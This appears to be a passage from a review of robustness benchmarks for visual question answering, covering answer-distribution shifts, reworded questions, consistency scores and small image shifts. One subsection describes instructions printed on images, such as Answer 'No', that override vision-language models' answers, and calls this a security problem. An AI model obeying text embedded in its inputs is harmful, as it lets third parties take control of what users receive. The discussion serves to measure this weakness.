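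The researchers did not want to abandon VQA-CP either. They recommended testing the same trained model on both the shifted test and the 8,000 held-out questions, and drawing conclusions only from the "other" questions. They also asked for baselines tuned as carefully as the new method, and for averages over several training runs where differences are small. For future datasets, they suggested several kinds and degrees of shift, so that no single trick could work on all of them. This seems to be their most useful proposal, because a method that reverses the habits learned in training does well when the answer frequencies are reversed but badly when they change only slightly, while a system that relies on the image should cope with both.

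### GQA-OOD: rare and common answers in one test

*Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should Vqa Expect Them To?* introduces GQA-OOD, a benchmark that keeps GQA's normal training data instead of re-splitting the dataset. Software generated GQA's questions from detailed descriptions of real photographs. Systems need no special training for GQA-OOD, and the same test covers both common and rare answers.

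GQA already sorts its questions into small groups by wording and by subject, such as questions about the colour of a rose or about objects on a wall. The researchers kept the groups with unbalanced answers. They measured balance by entropy, which is highest when every answer is equally common, and discarded groups that came within a tenth of that maximum. Inside each remaining group they applied this rule:

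an answer belongs to the tail if its count ≤ 1.2 × the average count per answer in the group

All other answers belong to the head. Suppose a group has 100 questions about roses, of which 60 have the answer "red", 20 "pink", 10 "white", 6 "yellow" and 4 "blue". The average is 20 questions per answer, so the limit is 24. "Red" is the head and everything else is the tail. Tail answers are therefore not always rare, since "pink" is correct for a fifth of the questions. In the actual test set, 1,063 of the 2,796 questions (38%) are in the tail.

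Head accuracy and tail accuracy are the shares of correct answers on the two sets. A third figure compares them:

gap = (head accuracy − tail accuracy) / tail accuracy

LXMERT, the best system in the study, got 57.7% on the head and 49.8% on the tail, a gap of 15.9% relative to the tail score. A network given no images had a gap of 45.0%. These differences are much smaller than the drops on VQA-CP, partly because the answer frequencies shift less.

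To test whether tail accuracy detects a learned bias toward common answers, the researchers trained BUTD on two versions of GQA's training data, one with partly balanced answer frequencies and one with the raw frequencies. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 60.7% with the balanced data and 59.8% with the raw data, but accuracy on the rarest answers was 24.6% and 18.3%. The model trained on the raw data had learned a stronger bias toward common answers, which barely affected its overall accuracy.

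Methods that had done well on VQA-CP did badly on GQA-OOD. The table gives results for BUTD with three of these methods. During training, all three use a separate component to capture the usual answers to a question, so that the main network is less likely to learn them. They remove this component for the test.

| System | VQA-CP | Head | Tail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 40.1% | 49.1% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
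| BUTD + RUBi | 44.2% | 40.8% | 35.7% | 14.3% |
| BUTD + LM | 52.0% | 35.9% | 32.2% | 11.5% |
| BUTD + BP | 39.9% | 34.5% | 30.8% | 12.0% |

LM gained 12 points on VQA-CP and lost 10 on GQA-OOD's rare answers. Its gap between common and rare answers looks like the best in the table, because its accuracy on common answers fell even further. Reports of the gap should therefore always include the accuracy on rare answers. These methods were developed for another dataset, and more tuning on GQA might have helped. But GQA-OOD has a validation set with the same kind of shift, so researchers can tune them without using the test set.

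The researchers gave one system the correct list of objects from GQA's annotations instead of an image, so it did not have to recognise anything. Its accuracy hardly changed as the answers became rarer, whereas the accuracy of ordinary systems dropped steeply. This fits the argument about bananas in the previous section that a system is less likely to fall back on the usual answer when it recognises objects accurately. It also suggests that better vision may improve accuracy on rare answers more than a training method that suppresses the common ones.

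GQA-OOD's questions come from templates and use a limited vocabulary, so they are less varied than the questions people ask.

### VQA-CE: questions on which shortcuts fail

VQA-CP and GQA-OOD both test for shortcuts based on the question. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) looked for shortcuts that also use the image. If a question in VQA v2 contains "what" and "sport" and the image shows a racket, the answer is nearly always "tennis". A system that has learned this combination does use the image, so its visual gain will be positive, but it may still answer incorrectly when asked "What sport field is in the background?" if the field behind the racket is for soccer.

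To find such combinations, the researchers listed the question's words, the objects a detector found in the image, and the answer for each training example. A program then searched for words and objects that often occurred with the same answer. The researchers kept a rule if its combination occurred at least about eight times and its answer was correct in at least 30% of those cases. The tennis rule applied to 667 training examples and gave the correct answer for 98% of them. There were about 1.12 million rules, many of them overlapping, and roughly nine in ten combined words with objects.

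Next they applied the rules to VQA v2's 214,354 validation questions. On 63,298 of them, every rule that applied gave a wrong answer. These counterexamples make up the VQA-CE test. On another 147,681, which the researchers called easy, at least one rule gave the right answer. Any system trained on VQA v2 can be evaluated on VQA-CE without retraining.

BUTD scored 63.52% overall and 33.91% on the counterexamples. ViLBERT, which was trained on captioned images before VQA, scored 67.77% and 39.24%. BLOCK was 0.37 points ahead of BUTD overall but a full point behind on the counterexamples, so its lead came from the easy questions.

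A fall of nearly 30 points cannot be attributed to shortcut use alone, because the selection removes every question that a crude rule can answer, and many of those are easy. The counterexamples also have fewer "yes" and "no" answers and probably include more questions on which people disagree. A human score on the same questions would help show how much harder they are. Dancette and colleagues also compared the systems' answers with individual rules, which is more direct. One rule answers "skateboarding" when a question contains "sport", "this" and "what" and the image contains a skateboard. It applied to 31 validation questions and was wrong on four of them, and both BUTD and ViLBERT gave its answer all 31 times. But the researchers picked this rule from over a million because the match was so close, so it shows that such copying happens, but not how often.

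They then re-tested the methods developed on VQA-CP by adding each one to BUTD. The table gives the resulting change in points. LMH is related to LM above, and CSS adds altered copies of the training examples.

| Added method | VQA-CP | VQA v2 overall | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | +4.49 | −1.64 | −1.66 |
| LMH | +12.31 | −2.37 | +0.35 |
| LMH + CSS | +19.21 | −9.97 | +0.45 |
| Random images | +15.63 | −0.18 | +0.50 |

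The largest gain on the counterexamples was half a point. Some shrinkage was to be expected, because these systems were trained on VQA v2, which has a weaker language prior to remove, and because most of the shortcuts involve objects, which the methods were not designed to handle. Even so, large gains on VQA-CP nearly vanish on this test, as they do on GQA-OOD, which is built on different principles. Together, the two tests support the Goodhart's law critique better than the foolish baselines could alone.

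### Training on one dataset and testing on another

In use, a system will meet questions that differ from its training questions in more than their answers. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) trained ViLBERT and ALBEF on each of four datasets and tested them on all four: VQA v2, GQA, Visual Genome (which has no yes/no questions) and VizWiz (photographs and spoken questions from people with impaired sight).

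Both models did worse on every dataset when they were trained on a different one. The smallest loss was 5.3 points, for a version of ALBEF that was trained on VQA v2 and tested on Visual Genome. The largest losses were on VizWiz, where 28% of the questions have no answer because the photograph is blurred, badly lit or doesn't show the object.

Part of the loss came from fixed answer lists. A classifier whose list comes from VQA v2 can score at most 43.6% on VizWiz, even if it always picks the best answer available. Versions that generated answers word by word usually lost less. But the classifiers also scored at least 21.5 points below the maximum their lists allowed, and a clear loss remained on questions whose answers were on both lists.

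Question wording also affected accuracy. After training on GQA, ViLBERT scored 47 points lower on Visual Genome than on GQA for questions with the answer "dog". GQA's questions about dogs usually contain the word "animal", while Visual Genome may ask "Who is holding the Frisbee?"

A model trained on another dataset may write "on table" where the reference answer is "table", and exact-match marking gives it no credit. When people judged the answers, accuracy rose by as much as 33.5 points. On most datasets it rose more for models trained elsewhere, so automatic marking had exaggerated their loss in accuracy, though some of the loss remained under human marking.

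Tests that change the answers, wording, photographs and scoring all at once come closest to what a user would experience, and they leave little room for tricks such as reversing the answers. But if a model loses 15 points on such a test, we can't tell how much of the loss is due to answer frequencies, the one factor that VQA-CP isolates.

### What "shift" means when the training data are secret

Measuring an answer-distribution shift requires both the training data and the test data. In every experiment so far, the researchers had the VQA training questions, but the developers of most leading VLMs do not publish their training data. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj call the training data of current models "web-scale and opaque", and describe how auditors look for test items in it after training, for instance by searching for shared runs of words.

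This difficulty was apparent before the current models appeared. Dancette and colleagues gave no VQA-CP score for ViLBERT because of its pretraining data. Agrawal and colleagues did test ViLBERT on VQA-CP in 2022, but left out much larger models that answer without training on a VQA dataset. They noted that "out-of-distribution" is hard to define for those models because they have seen so much data.

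The VQA-CP test set mixes training and validation questions from VQA v2, and about two-thirds of the combined pool comes from the training set. A VLM trained on those public training questions has therefore probably seen about two-thirds of the VQA-CP test questions and their answers. A high score could mean that the model uses the image or that it has memorized the question. A low score would be slightly more informative, but it would still be unclear which answer frequencies the model had learned. Fine-tuning on the VQA-CP training set does not solve this, because it cannot remove what the model learned earlier.

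One substitute for unknown training frequencies is the answer a model gives to a question without the image. Ma and colleagues used such answers in the study of rare scenes described earlier, where they kept the questions that a model answered wrongly without the image. This substitute is imperfect because the model's answer may change with the prompt, but it requires no access to the training data.

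Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, redefine the shift in terms of the picture. They argue that training on captioned images teaches a model mostly about the main things in a scene, since captions mention those. They therefore count an object as out-of-distribution if it has little to do with the rest of the scene, or if it appears in an unusual form. Their argument rests on a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

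PMI(image, name) = log [ p(image, name) / (p(image) × p(name)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is high when an image and the name of an object occur together much more often than chance would predict. It should be high for a portrait of a dog and the word "dog", and low for an office photograph with a mug at its edge and the word "mug". Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a secret training set, so the researchers use the scores of models trained to match images with captions, which should rise and fall with PMI. If all the matching models flag an object as out-of-distribution, its question goes into a hard set; if they disagree, it goes into a simple set. People then check the items. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes/no questions, 18,000 of them hard.

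The ten VLMs in the study did notably worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Lin and colleagues take this drop, together with the negligible overlap with the training data of open models, as signs that the items are outside what the models learned. The drop alone is weak evidence, because an object that several models fail to match with its name may be small, half hidden or oddly shaped, which makes it harder to recognise whatever the training data contained. OODBench is best read as a test of inconspicuous and unusual objects, not of whether a model gives "tennis" too often.

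Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, consider questions of the form "Is there a keyboard?" and cues that suggest an answer. For example, a desk with a monitor and a mouse suggests that there is a keyboard, and this cue misleads if there is none. They define the shift as the share of test questions on which the cue misleads, without reference to the training data. Labels make it possible to count these questions directly. When the labels are missing, a separate detector estimates the share.

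To find out how much a model relies on the cue, they erase an object from 100 photographs, leave its usual companions in place, and ask whether the object is there. They subtract the model's error rate for an unrelated object that is also absent from the edited picture. With a single cue, the prediction for a new set of questions is

predicted error = error on ordinary questions + reliance × shift

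Suppose model A has an ordinary error of 10% and a reliance of 0.30, and model B has an ordinary error of 15% and a reliance of 0.05. If the cue never misleads, A has the lower error. If it misleads on half of the questions, A's predicted error is 25% and B's is 17.5%. Their predicted errors are equal when the cue misleads on 20% of the questions, so any single ranking of the two models would be wrong for some users.

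Real rankings behave similarly. Among 18 open VLMs, the ranking by error on questions about random objects was nearly unrelated to the ranking by false "yes" answers about absent objects that the scene suggested (rank correlation −0.15). The researchers also preregistered a prediction and tested it on new images where the cue misled on 80% of the questions. On two collections, the model chosen by predicted error had an error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for the model chosen by ordinary error alone. The predicted improvement did not appear on a third collection, COCO.

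They also released a benchmark, CueDial, in which the share of misleading questions rises in steps from zero to one half. Teney and colleagues had asked for something close to this, with several degrees of shift instead of one extreme. Half of the answers are "yes" at every step, so a model cannot raise its score by reversing a habit of saying "yes". However, somebody has to name the cue beforehand, and the detector needs between 650 and 1,200 labelled questions to estimate the shift. CueDial and OODBench also contain only yes/no questions, so neither can be used to test whether a current VLM answers "red" too often when asked the colour of a rose.

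## Reworded questions: VQA-Rephrasings

Tests such as VQA-CP change how often each answer is correct but keep the original wording of every question. In use, people will word the same question differently, and they should all get the same answer. Shah and colleagues built VQA-Rephrasings to test whether they do. It contains 40,504 questions from the VQA v2 validation set, one for each photograph, and three rewordings of each.

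The researchers collected the rewordings in two stages. Annotators first saw a question with its correct answer and reworded the question so that the answer stayed correct. For example, "How many parking meters do you see?" became "What is the quantity of parking meters present?" In the second stage, annotators compared each rewording with the original and flagged it if it was ungrammatical or its plausible answer differed. They flagged 1,320 of the 121,512 rewordings, about 1%, and the researchers sent those back to the first stage.

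Shah and colleagues then tested four leading systems of the time, all trained on VQA v2's training questions without any of the rewordings.

| System | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on rewordings | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 59.08% | 46.87% | 12.21 |
| BUTD (2017 challenge winner) | 61.51% | 51.22% | 10.29 |
| Pythia (2018 challenge winner) | 64.08% | 54.20% | 9.88 |
| BAN | 64.97% | 55.87% | 9.10 |

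Both columns use the same photographs and reference answers, so the whole drop must come from the questions. For one photograph, Pythia gave four different answers ("banana", "remote", "paper" and "pizza") to four versions of "What is in the basket?"

These systems are obsolete, and they had probably seen few questions with phrases like "the quantity of parking meters present". A VLM has learned from far more text, so it would probably lose less accuracy when questions are reworded, although MUTAN, the only one of the four with a pretrained sentence encoder, lost the most.

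### When a rewording asks a different question

Because the annotators knew the correct answer, they could write a question that had the same answer for that photograph but a different meaning. For example, "Does this harbor cater to luxury yachts or fishing boats?" was reworded as "Are there more yachts or fishing boats?", which changes the subject from what the harbour is for to which boats are there now.

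Suppose a fishing harbour hosts a regatta, and the photograph shows nets and crates all over the quay, four trawlers and fifteen yachts. The harbour still caters to fishing boats, but there are more yachts, so the two questions have different answers. In the photograph that Shah and colleagues used, the two answers presumably agree, since the item passed the check. The change then preserves the label, but it is not a true rephrasing. A system that gets only the first question right may simply be bad at counting boats.

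"Do the pillows match the bedspread?" has a similar problem. One of its rewordings is "Is the pattern on pillows and bedspread similar?", but a blue striped pillow can have a similar pattern to a red striped bedspread without matching it. Both examples are among the only nine rewordings that the paper prints as illustrations, so the 1% that annotators flagged probably understates how often the meaning shifted. Some of the 9 to 12 points that the systems lost therefore probably came from questions whose meaning had changed.

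### The consensus score

To measure whether a system gets a question right however someone words it, Shah and colleagues defined the consensus score. For a question with several wordings, it is

CS(k) = number of k-sized subsets of the wordings in which every answer is right / number of k-sized subsets

VQA-Rephrasings has four wordings of each question, counting the original. Suppose a system answers three of them correctly:

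| k | Subsets of size k | Subsets with every answer right | CS(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The published score is the average over all questions. CS(1) is the share of individual answers that are correct, and CS(4) is the share of questions that the system answers correctly in all four wordings. An answer counts as correct if it earns any credit under the VQA formula, so it only has to match one of the ten human answers.

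BAN's CS(k) fell from 64.9% at k = 1 to 39.9% at k = 4. If its errors had been spread at random across all the wordings, CS(4) would have been about 18% (0.649 to the fourth power). If it had always got all four wordings right or all four wrong, CS(4) would have stayed at 64.9%. The actual result is about halfway between those two values.

The consensus score measures correctness as well as consistency. A system that gives the same wrong answer to all four wordings is consistent but scores 0 for every k. A system can also switch between two answers that both earn credit and still score 1. A higher CS(4) may therefore mean only that a system is more accurate. BAN's CS(4) is 7.1 points above MUTAN's, but BAN is already 8.2 points ahead at k = 1.

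Some of the published scores do not fit the formula. For any single question, the score falls at least as much from k = 2 to k = 3 as from k = 3 to k = 4, so the averages should too. BAN's average instead falls by 5.6 points and then by 7.6, and the scores for MUTAN and Pythia have the same problem. The evaluation program may have differed slightly from the formula. The mismatch is about two points at most, so it does not affect the large falls, but it makes small differences between systems hard to trust.

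### Training on generated rewordings

Shah and colleagues also proposed a way to make systems more robust without collecting any more questions. It adds a second network, which writes questions, and works in a cycle:

1. The VQA system answers a training question.
2. The question writer receives the system's probabilities for the possible answers, together with the parts of the image that the system relied on, and writes a question to fit them.
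3. The VQA system answers this new question.

Training then reduces a sum of three penalties:

total = penalty for the first answer + λ_G × penalty for the new question + λ_C × penalty for the second answer

The first and third penalties are high when the system's answer is wrong, and the second is high when the new question differs from the original. The researchers set λ_G to 1 and λ_C to 0.5. The question writer is trained to reproduce the original question, so its questions vary only because it does this imperfectly and because the researchers add random noise to its input.

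Many of the generated questions were poor. When BUTD trained on all of them, its accuracy on VQA v2's validation questions fell from 65.05% to 60.84%. The researchers therefore kept a generated question only if the VQA system answered it correctly or if its numerical representation was very close to the original question's. They also added the third penalty only after both networks had trained for a while. With these changes, BUTD reached 65.53%.

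| System | Accuracy on rewordings | Drop from originals (points) | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 51.22% → 52.58% | 10.29 → 9.86 | 34.47% → 42.55% |
| Pythia | 54.20% → 55.65% | 9.88 → 8.87 | 39.49% → 44.30% |
| BAN | 55.87% → 56.59% | 9.10 → 9.28 | 39.87% → 48.18% |

CS(4) rose by 5 to 8 points, while accuracy on the rewordings rose by only about one. After the training, the systems gave few additional right answers, but those answers were concentrated on fewer questions, so more questions were answered correctly in every wording. Accuracy alone would suggest that the method hardly worked, and BAN's drop in accuracy from the original questions to the rewordings even grew slightly.

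### MM-R3: a control for randomness

In *MM-R3*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) asked each VLM the same question four times and compared those answers with its answers to three rewordings, to separate the effect of rewording from the model's ordinary randomness. GPT-3.5 wrote the 3,516 rewordings. The original questions were all longer than ten words. Some were about infographics, and others were about photographs and required outside knowledge.

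For each pair of answers to the same item, a language model rated how similar they were in meaning. A pair counted as consistent if the rating was above 0.7. An answer counted as accurate if it contained the reference answer.

| Model | Accuracy, repeated → reworded | Consistency, repeated → reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.1% → 47.0% | 85.4% → 60.9% |
| GPT-4V | 53.3% → 50.2% | 76.1% → 55.3% |
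| Gemini | 47.5% → 39.4% | 86.8% → 58.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 52.1% → 36.3% | 93.3% → 55.3% |
| BLIP-2 | 30.3% → 25.1% | 100% → 48.2% |

GPT-4o's answers disagreed in 39.1% of pairs when the question was reworded. They also disagreed in 14.6% of pairs in the control, where the question was identical, so the rewording does not explain all of the disagreement. BLIP-2 ran with randomness turned off and always gave the same answer to a repeated question, so all of its inconsistency came from the rewording.

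All of these models are now old, but their results show that accuracy is a poor guide to consistency. On the reworded questions, GPT-4V was 14 points more accurate than Qwen-VL-Chat but no more consistent. Consistency on reworded questions is also a poor guide to consistency on altered images. Qwen-VL-Chat was among the more consistent models on reworded questions but the least consistent on restyled photographs.

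Some of the loss is due to faulty rewordings. People checked 300 rewordings and judged 93% equivalent to the original question. If the other 7% are spread evenly, about 13.5% of pairs contain at least one question with a changed meaning. These pairs could explain up to about half of GPT-4o's 24.6-point loss.

A rewording can preserve a question's meaning but change the kind of answer its grammar seems to call for. In one item, the question was what some copper vessels were made of. One rewording began "Can you identify the material", and four of the open models answered "yes". A person would have understood this as a polite request to name the material. The prompt also included an instruction to answer very briefly, which probably made "yes" more likely.

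Chou and colleagues also tried to improve consistency, by adding a small trained network to existing models. This raised BLIP-2's consistency on the reworded questions by about ten points but lowered its accuracy by one point. The cycle training had likewise made answers more consistent without making more of them correct.

### Recent models: steady scores and changed answers

When Agarwal and colleagues erased irrelevant objects, many answers changed but accuracy stayed almost the same. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with reworded questions about scans of pathology tissue slides. They gave multiple-choice questions to three VLMs (SlideChat, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3) and to a text-only version of Qwen3. They reworded each question in several ways and kept the slide and the options unchanged.

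Accuracy did not change measurably for any of the four systems, but between 8% and 23% of the answers changed. When the researchers also varied the sentence that introduces the question, or added a line giving the model a role, 25% of the answers changed. Even SlideChat, the most stable system, changed a quarter of its answers when only the introductory sentence differed.

Zhang and colleagues call this instability disqualifying in the clinic, where the same case must get the same diagnosis. That is a reasonable standard for a finished product, but the range of 8% to 23% is hard to interpret. One of the four systems was given no slides, so it had to guess whenever the question did not reveal the answer, and rewording a question can easily change a guess. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often answers changed when an identical question was asked twice, so some of the changes may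 not be due to the wording.

SlideChat, the most stable system, hardly used the slides. In another experiment from the same paper, it answered 74.82% of questions correctly with the slide and 74.41% without it. A low flip rate under rewording is therefore no evidence that a system uses the image.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, found fairly high stability for a simpler kind of question. They used images of familiar objects in altered colours, such as a blue banana, and asked for the colour in eight ways, ranging from "What color is the banana?" to "Looking at the image, what color would you say the banana is?" They checked whether the model gave a higher score to the colour in the image or to the object's usual colour at the start of the answer, rather than comparing complete answers.

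The test used three small VLMs, with 100 images each. On average, rewording the question left the winning colour the same as with the basic wording in 93.9% of comparisons, and the same colour won in all eight wordings for 81.7% of images. If the changes were random, only about 64% of images would have kept the same colour in all eight wordings (0.939 to the seventh power). The changes were therefore concentrated in a minority of images, probably those where the two colours had nearly equal scores.

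This is better than the pathology results, but the test is also easier because the questions are short and the models choose between only two colours. However, the colour in each image conflicts with the models' prior, which should make their answers less stable than they would be for a yellow banana.

Larger models were not always more consistent. Qwen2-VL-72B's answers to reworded questions matched its answer to the basic question 93% of the time, but InternVL2-26B's matched only 80% of the time. When InternVL2-26B was asked "Can you tell me the color of the banana?" or "Describe the color of the banana in the image", the colour in the image scored higher in only 55–57% of cases, against more than 76% for the other wordings. The method may exaggerate this difference. A natural reply to "Can you tell me" starts with "Yes" or "The", so the scores for "blue" and "yellow" as the first word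 may not show which colour the model would have named.

### Changing the form of the answer

A stronger change is to turn an open question into one with a fixed set of answers. "What color is the helmet?" might become "Is the helmet light blue?" or a choice among four colours. All three questions can be answered from the same part of the image, but they are not rephrasings of each other, because each calls for a different answer. The yes/no version is also the easiest to guess, and the open one is the hardest.

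Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Tinted Frames* that models that answer an open question correctly often get a yes/no or multiple-choice version of it wrong. For each open question a model answered correctly, they had GPT-5.1 write both versions, and they counted the model as inconsistent if it got either wrong. On questions from GQA, models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma3 and GLM4.1V families were inconsistent more than 15% of the time. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate reached 38% on SeedBench, a broader benchmark, and questions about counting and spatial relations were among the worst.

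These rates count only changes from right to wrong, so they are not comparable with the pathology flip rates, which include every changed answer. The design also tends to raise the rates. Some of the original correct answers will have been lucky guesses, and the model then has two chances to fail. In a human check of 100 conversions of each kind, 96.5% of the yes/no versions and 94.8% of the multiple-choice versions had correct answers. If the errors are independent, about 8.5% of the open questions have at least one faulty version, which could account for as much as half of a 15% inconsistency rate. The order of the options can also affect answers to the multiple-choice versions.

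Fan and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the output. With the open questions, 19% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention went to the part of the image containing the object in question, compared with 12–13% for the yes/no and multiple-choice versions. The researchers conclude that misplaced attention is the main cause of the inconsistency, but their test of this shows only that it is one of the causes. When they shifted attention back towards the object, accuracy on the GQA questions rose by about 1.3 points, though their correction was rough and may have missed part of the effect.

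### Opposite and linked questions

Some rewordings reverse the question. If the answer to "Are the frisbee and the dress the same color?" is "no", the answer to "Are they different colors?" should be "yes". Counting these pairs as rephrasings would penalize a model for correctly changing its answer and reward it for contradicting itself.

In *Describe, Don't Decide*, Wu and Latecki (2026) tested eight VLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters on both versions of 670 GQA questions about whether two things have the same colour or material. On average, the models contradicted themselves on 31.4% of the questions.

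Wu and Latecki attribute this to a fixed preference in each model. Qwen3.5, for example, was right on 97.0% of the pairs that differed but only 25.6% of those that were the same. Because three-quarters of the test pairs differ, it was still the most accurate of the eight models, at 79.1%.

However, a preference for the conclusion "different" cannot explain the contradictions. A model that always reached that conclusion would answer "no" to the first version and "yes" to the second, which is consistent. A model contradicts itself only when it gives the same answer to both. This requires a preference for the word "yes" or "no", or so much uncertainty that a small change of wording changes the answer. The models probably have both kinds of preference to different degrees.

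The models often had enough information to answer correctly. When Wu and Latecki asked about each thing separately and compared the two replies, the comparison gave the right answer in 66.3% of the 1,679 cases that the models had got wrong. Wording the question in three ways and taking a vote helped much less, raising average accuracy from 72.4% to 73.0% on a larger set of comparison questions. Voting removes errors that depend on wording, so most of these errors must have persisted across wordings.

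Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also reversed the question, asking "Which is smaller?" instead of "Which is bigger?" Agreement with the original result was only 48–54%, which they take as a sign that the models were partly reacting to keywords. The two questions have different right answers, so this figure does not measure stability under rephrasing or weaken the 93.9% figure for colours.

Questions can also be linked without being opposites. Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, built a benchmark called ConVBench from pairs such as "Has the batter hit the ball?" and "Is the ball flying towards or away from the batter?" They describe the two questions as logically equivalent, and people checked every pair. But a missed ball also flies away from the batter once it has passed him, so a correct answer to the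 second question does not show whether he hit it. A model that can handle any rephrasing may still fail one of the questions because that question requires an extra step of reasoning.

Jing and colleagues count a model as consistent on a pair of questions if it gets both right or both wrong. GPT-4.1 was consistent on 76.8% of pairs and got both right on 71.0%, so nearly all of its consistency came from correct answers. DeepSeek-VL2-tiny was consistent on 62.1% but got both right on only 4.4%.

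## Small shifts and crops: the 2025 stability study

Checking that a reworded question still means the same thing takes some work. Shifting a photograph two pixels sideways needs far less checking, because most people wouldn't notice the difference. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested VLMs with changes of about this size. In their opening example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" when asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, and "no" after the picture moved two pixels to the left. The model's probabilities swung widely from one small shift to the next, so the changed answer wasn't just the result of a near tie.

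Image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories, had this weakness before VLMs existed. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that a single imperceptible change to an image fooled them about 30% of the time.

### The models, questions and changes

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya made 27 altered versions of every image:

| Change | Versions | What it does |
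|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 8 | Moves the image 4 to 16 pixels left or right; what leaves one side reappears on the other |
| Padding or cropping | 8 | Adds a border of 4 to 16 pixels, or cuts that much off every side |
| Scaling | 1 | Shrinks the image to 90% of its size |
| Scaling with padding | 2 | Shrinks it to 90% and restores the old size with a black or white border |
| Rotation | 2 | Turns it 30 degrees either way, without cutting off the corners |
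| Overlaid text | 6 | Prints red text near the centre, such as: Answer "No" |

They also had a language model, Qwen3-8B, write ten rephrasings of each question and translate it into eleven languages.

The questions came from four benchmarks: NaturalBench, which has balanced image pairs; SeedBench, which covers many kinds of question about a scene; TextVQA, about text in photographs; and DocVQA, about documents. The five open models were LLaVA-1.5-7B, Phi-3.5-Vision, InternVL3.5-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers turned off random word choice, so a changed answer should come from the changed input. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only on the first 560 NaturalBench items.

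### Answer entropy and the two instability figures

To measure how much a model's answers vary, Rosenfeld and colleagues put its answers to the original and all the altered versions of an item together and calculated their entropy:

H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ

Here pₐ is the share of answers that are a, and the sum runs over all the different answers. If all 28 answers are "yes", H is 0. With natural logarithms, H is about 0.15 if 27 are "yes" and one is "no", and about 0.69 if they split evenly. The researchers call an item stable only if H is exactly 0, so one changed answer makes it unstable.

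They then report two figures for each model: the flip rate and the share of items affected at least once, meaning that at least one altered version changed the answer. On NaturalBench the results were:

| Model | Flip rate, all changes | Items affected, all changes | Flip rate, shifts only | Items affected, shifts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 36% | 6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 52% | 8% | 24% |
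| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 23% | 4% | 11% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 7% | 36% | 5% | 14% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 6% | 32% | 5% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 93% | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 49% | 7% | 17% |

The 6% is the relevant figure for someone who submits one slightly shifted photograph to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The 36% is the share of items for which at least one of 27 changes altered the model's answer. Trying more changes can raise that share but not lower it, so it is not comparable with figures from studies that used a different number of changes.

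Even so, 36% is low for 27 attempts. If every change had an independent 7% chance of altering the answer, the share of items affected would be

1 − 0.93²⁷ ≈ 0.86

The changed answers must therefore cluster on certain items. With 27 altered versions per item and a 7% rate of change, each item has about 1.9 changed answers on average. These all fall on 36% of the items, so the answer to an affected item changes on an average of about five of its 27 versions.

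Qwen2.5-VL-7B also had between 34% and 38% of items affected on the other three benchmarks, so NaturalBench's deliberately confusing photographs do not explain the effect. The type of question matters more. On SeedBench, shifts affected 31% of counting questions and 31% of text-reading questions, but only 14% of questions about understanding the scene as a whole. Slight shifts may disturb counting and reading more easily because a count or a word can depend on a few small details.

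The unequal numbers of versions also distort comparisons between the types of change. There were eight shifts and one scaling, so shifting had more chances to change an answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, shifts affected 17% of items and scaling 8%, but a single shifted image changed the answer 6% of the time, compared with 8% for a single scaled image.

### Instructions printed on the picture

GPT-4o's 93% comes almost entirely from the overlaid text, which alone affected 92% of items. Its flip rate was 8% for every other type of change. The paper does not give the share of items affected without the text, but it must be at least 19%, the figure for shifts.

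The text changed GPT-4o's answer in 34% of cases, or about two of the six texts per item. One of those texts was an instruction to answer "I dont know", and another was a request to answer "Maybe". A model that followed only one of these two would still count as affected on nearly every item. The text changed Gemini's answer less often, in 12% of cases, and affected 41% of items.

A breakdown by correct answer suggests that the wording of the red text matters more than the fact that it covers part of the picture. When the correct answer was "yes", accuracy fell from 73% to 52% with the text Answer "No" and rose to 81% with Answer "Yes". When the options were A and B, the same texts changed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

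In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by varying the contents of a box of fixed size. On Qwen3-VL-2B, an instruction naming an answer the model had not chosen changed its answer 19.2% of the time, compared with 6.4% for random characters and 4.3% for an empty box. Most of the effect therefore comes from the model reading the text as an instruction. This is a security problem, but it has little to do with how a model handles ordinary photographs, so a robustness figure for them should leave it out.

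### Stable answers are more often right

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of the original NaturalBench items correctly. Its accuracy was 88% on items unaffected by any image change, and 91% on those also unaffected by rephrasing or translation. This last group made up 43% of the benchmark.

If 71% of items were visually stable, as this part of the paper reports, then based on these figures the model answered about 56% of the unstable ones correctly. If only 64% were stable, as the earlier results imply, it answered about 62% correctly. Both are only a little better than guessing, since most of the questions are yes/no.

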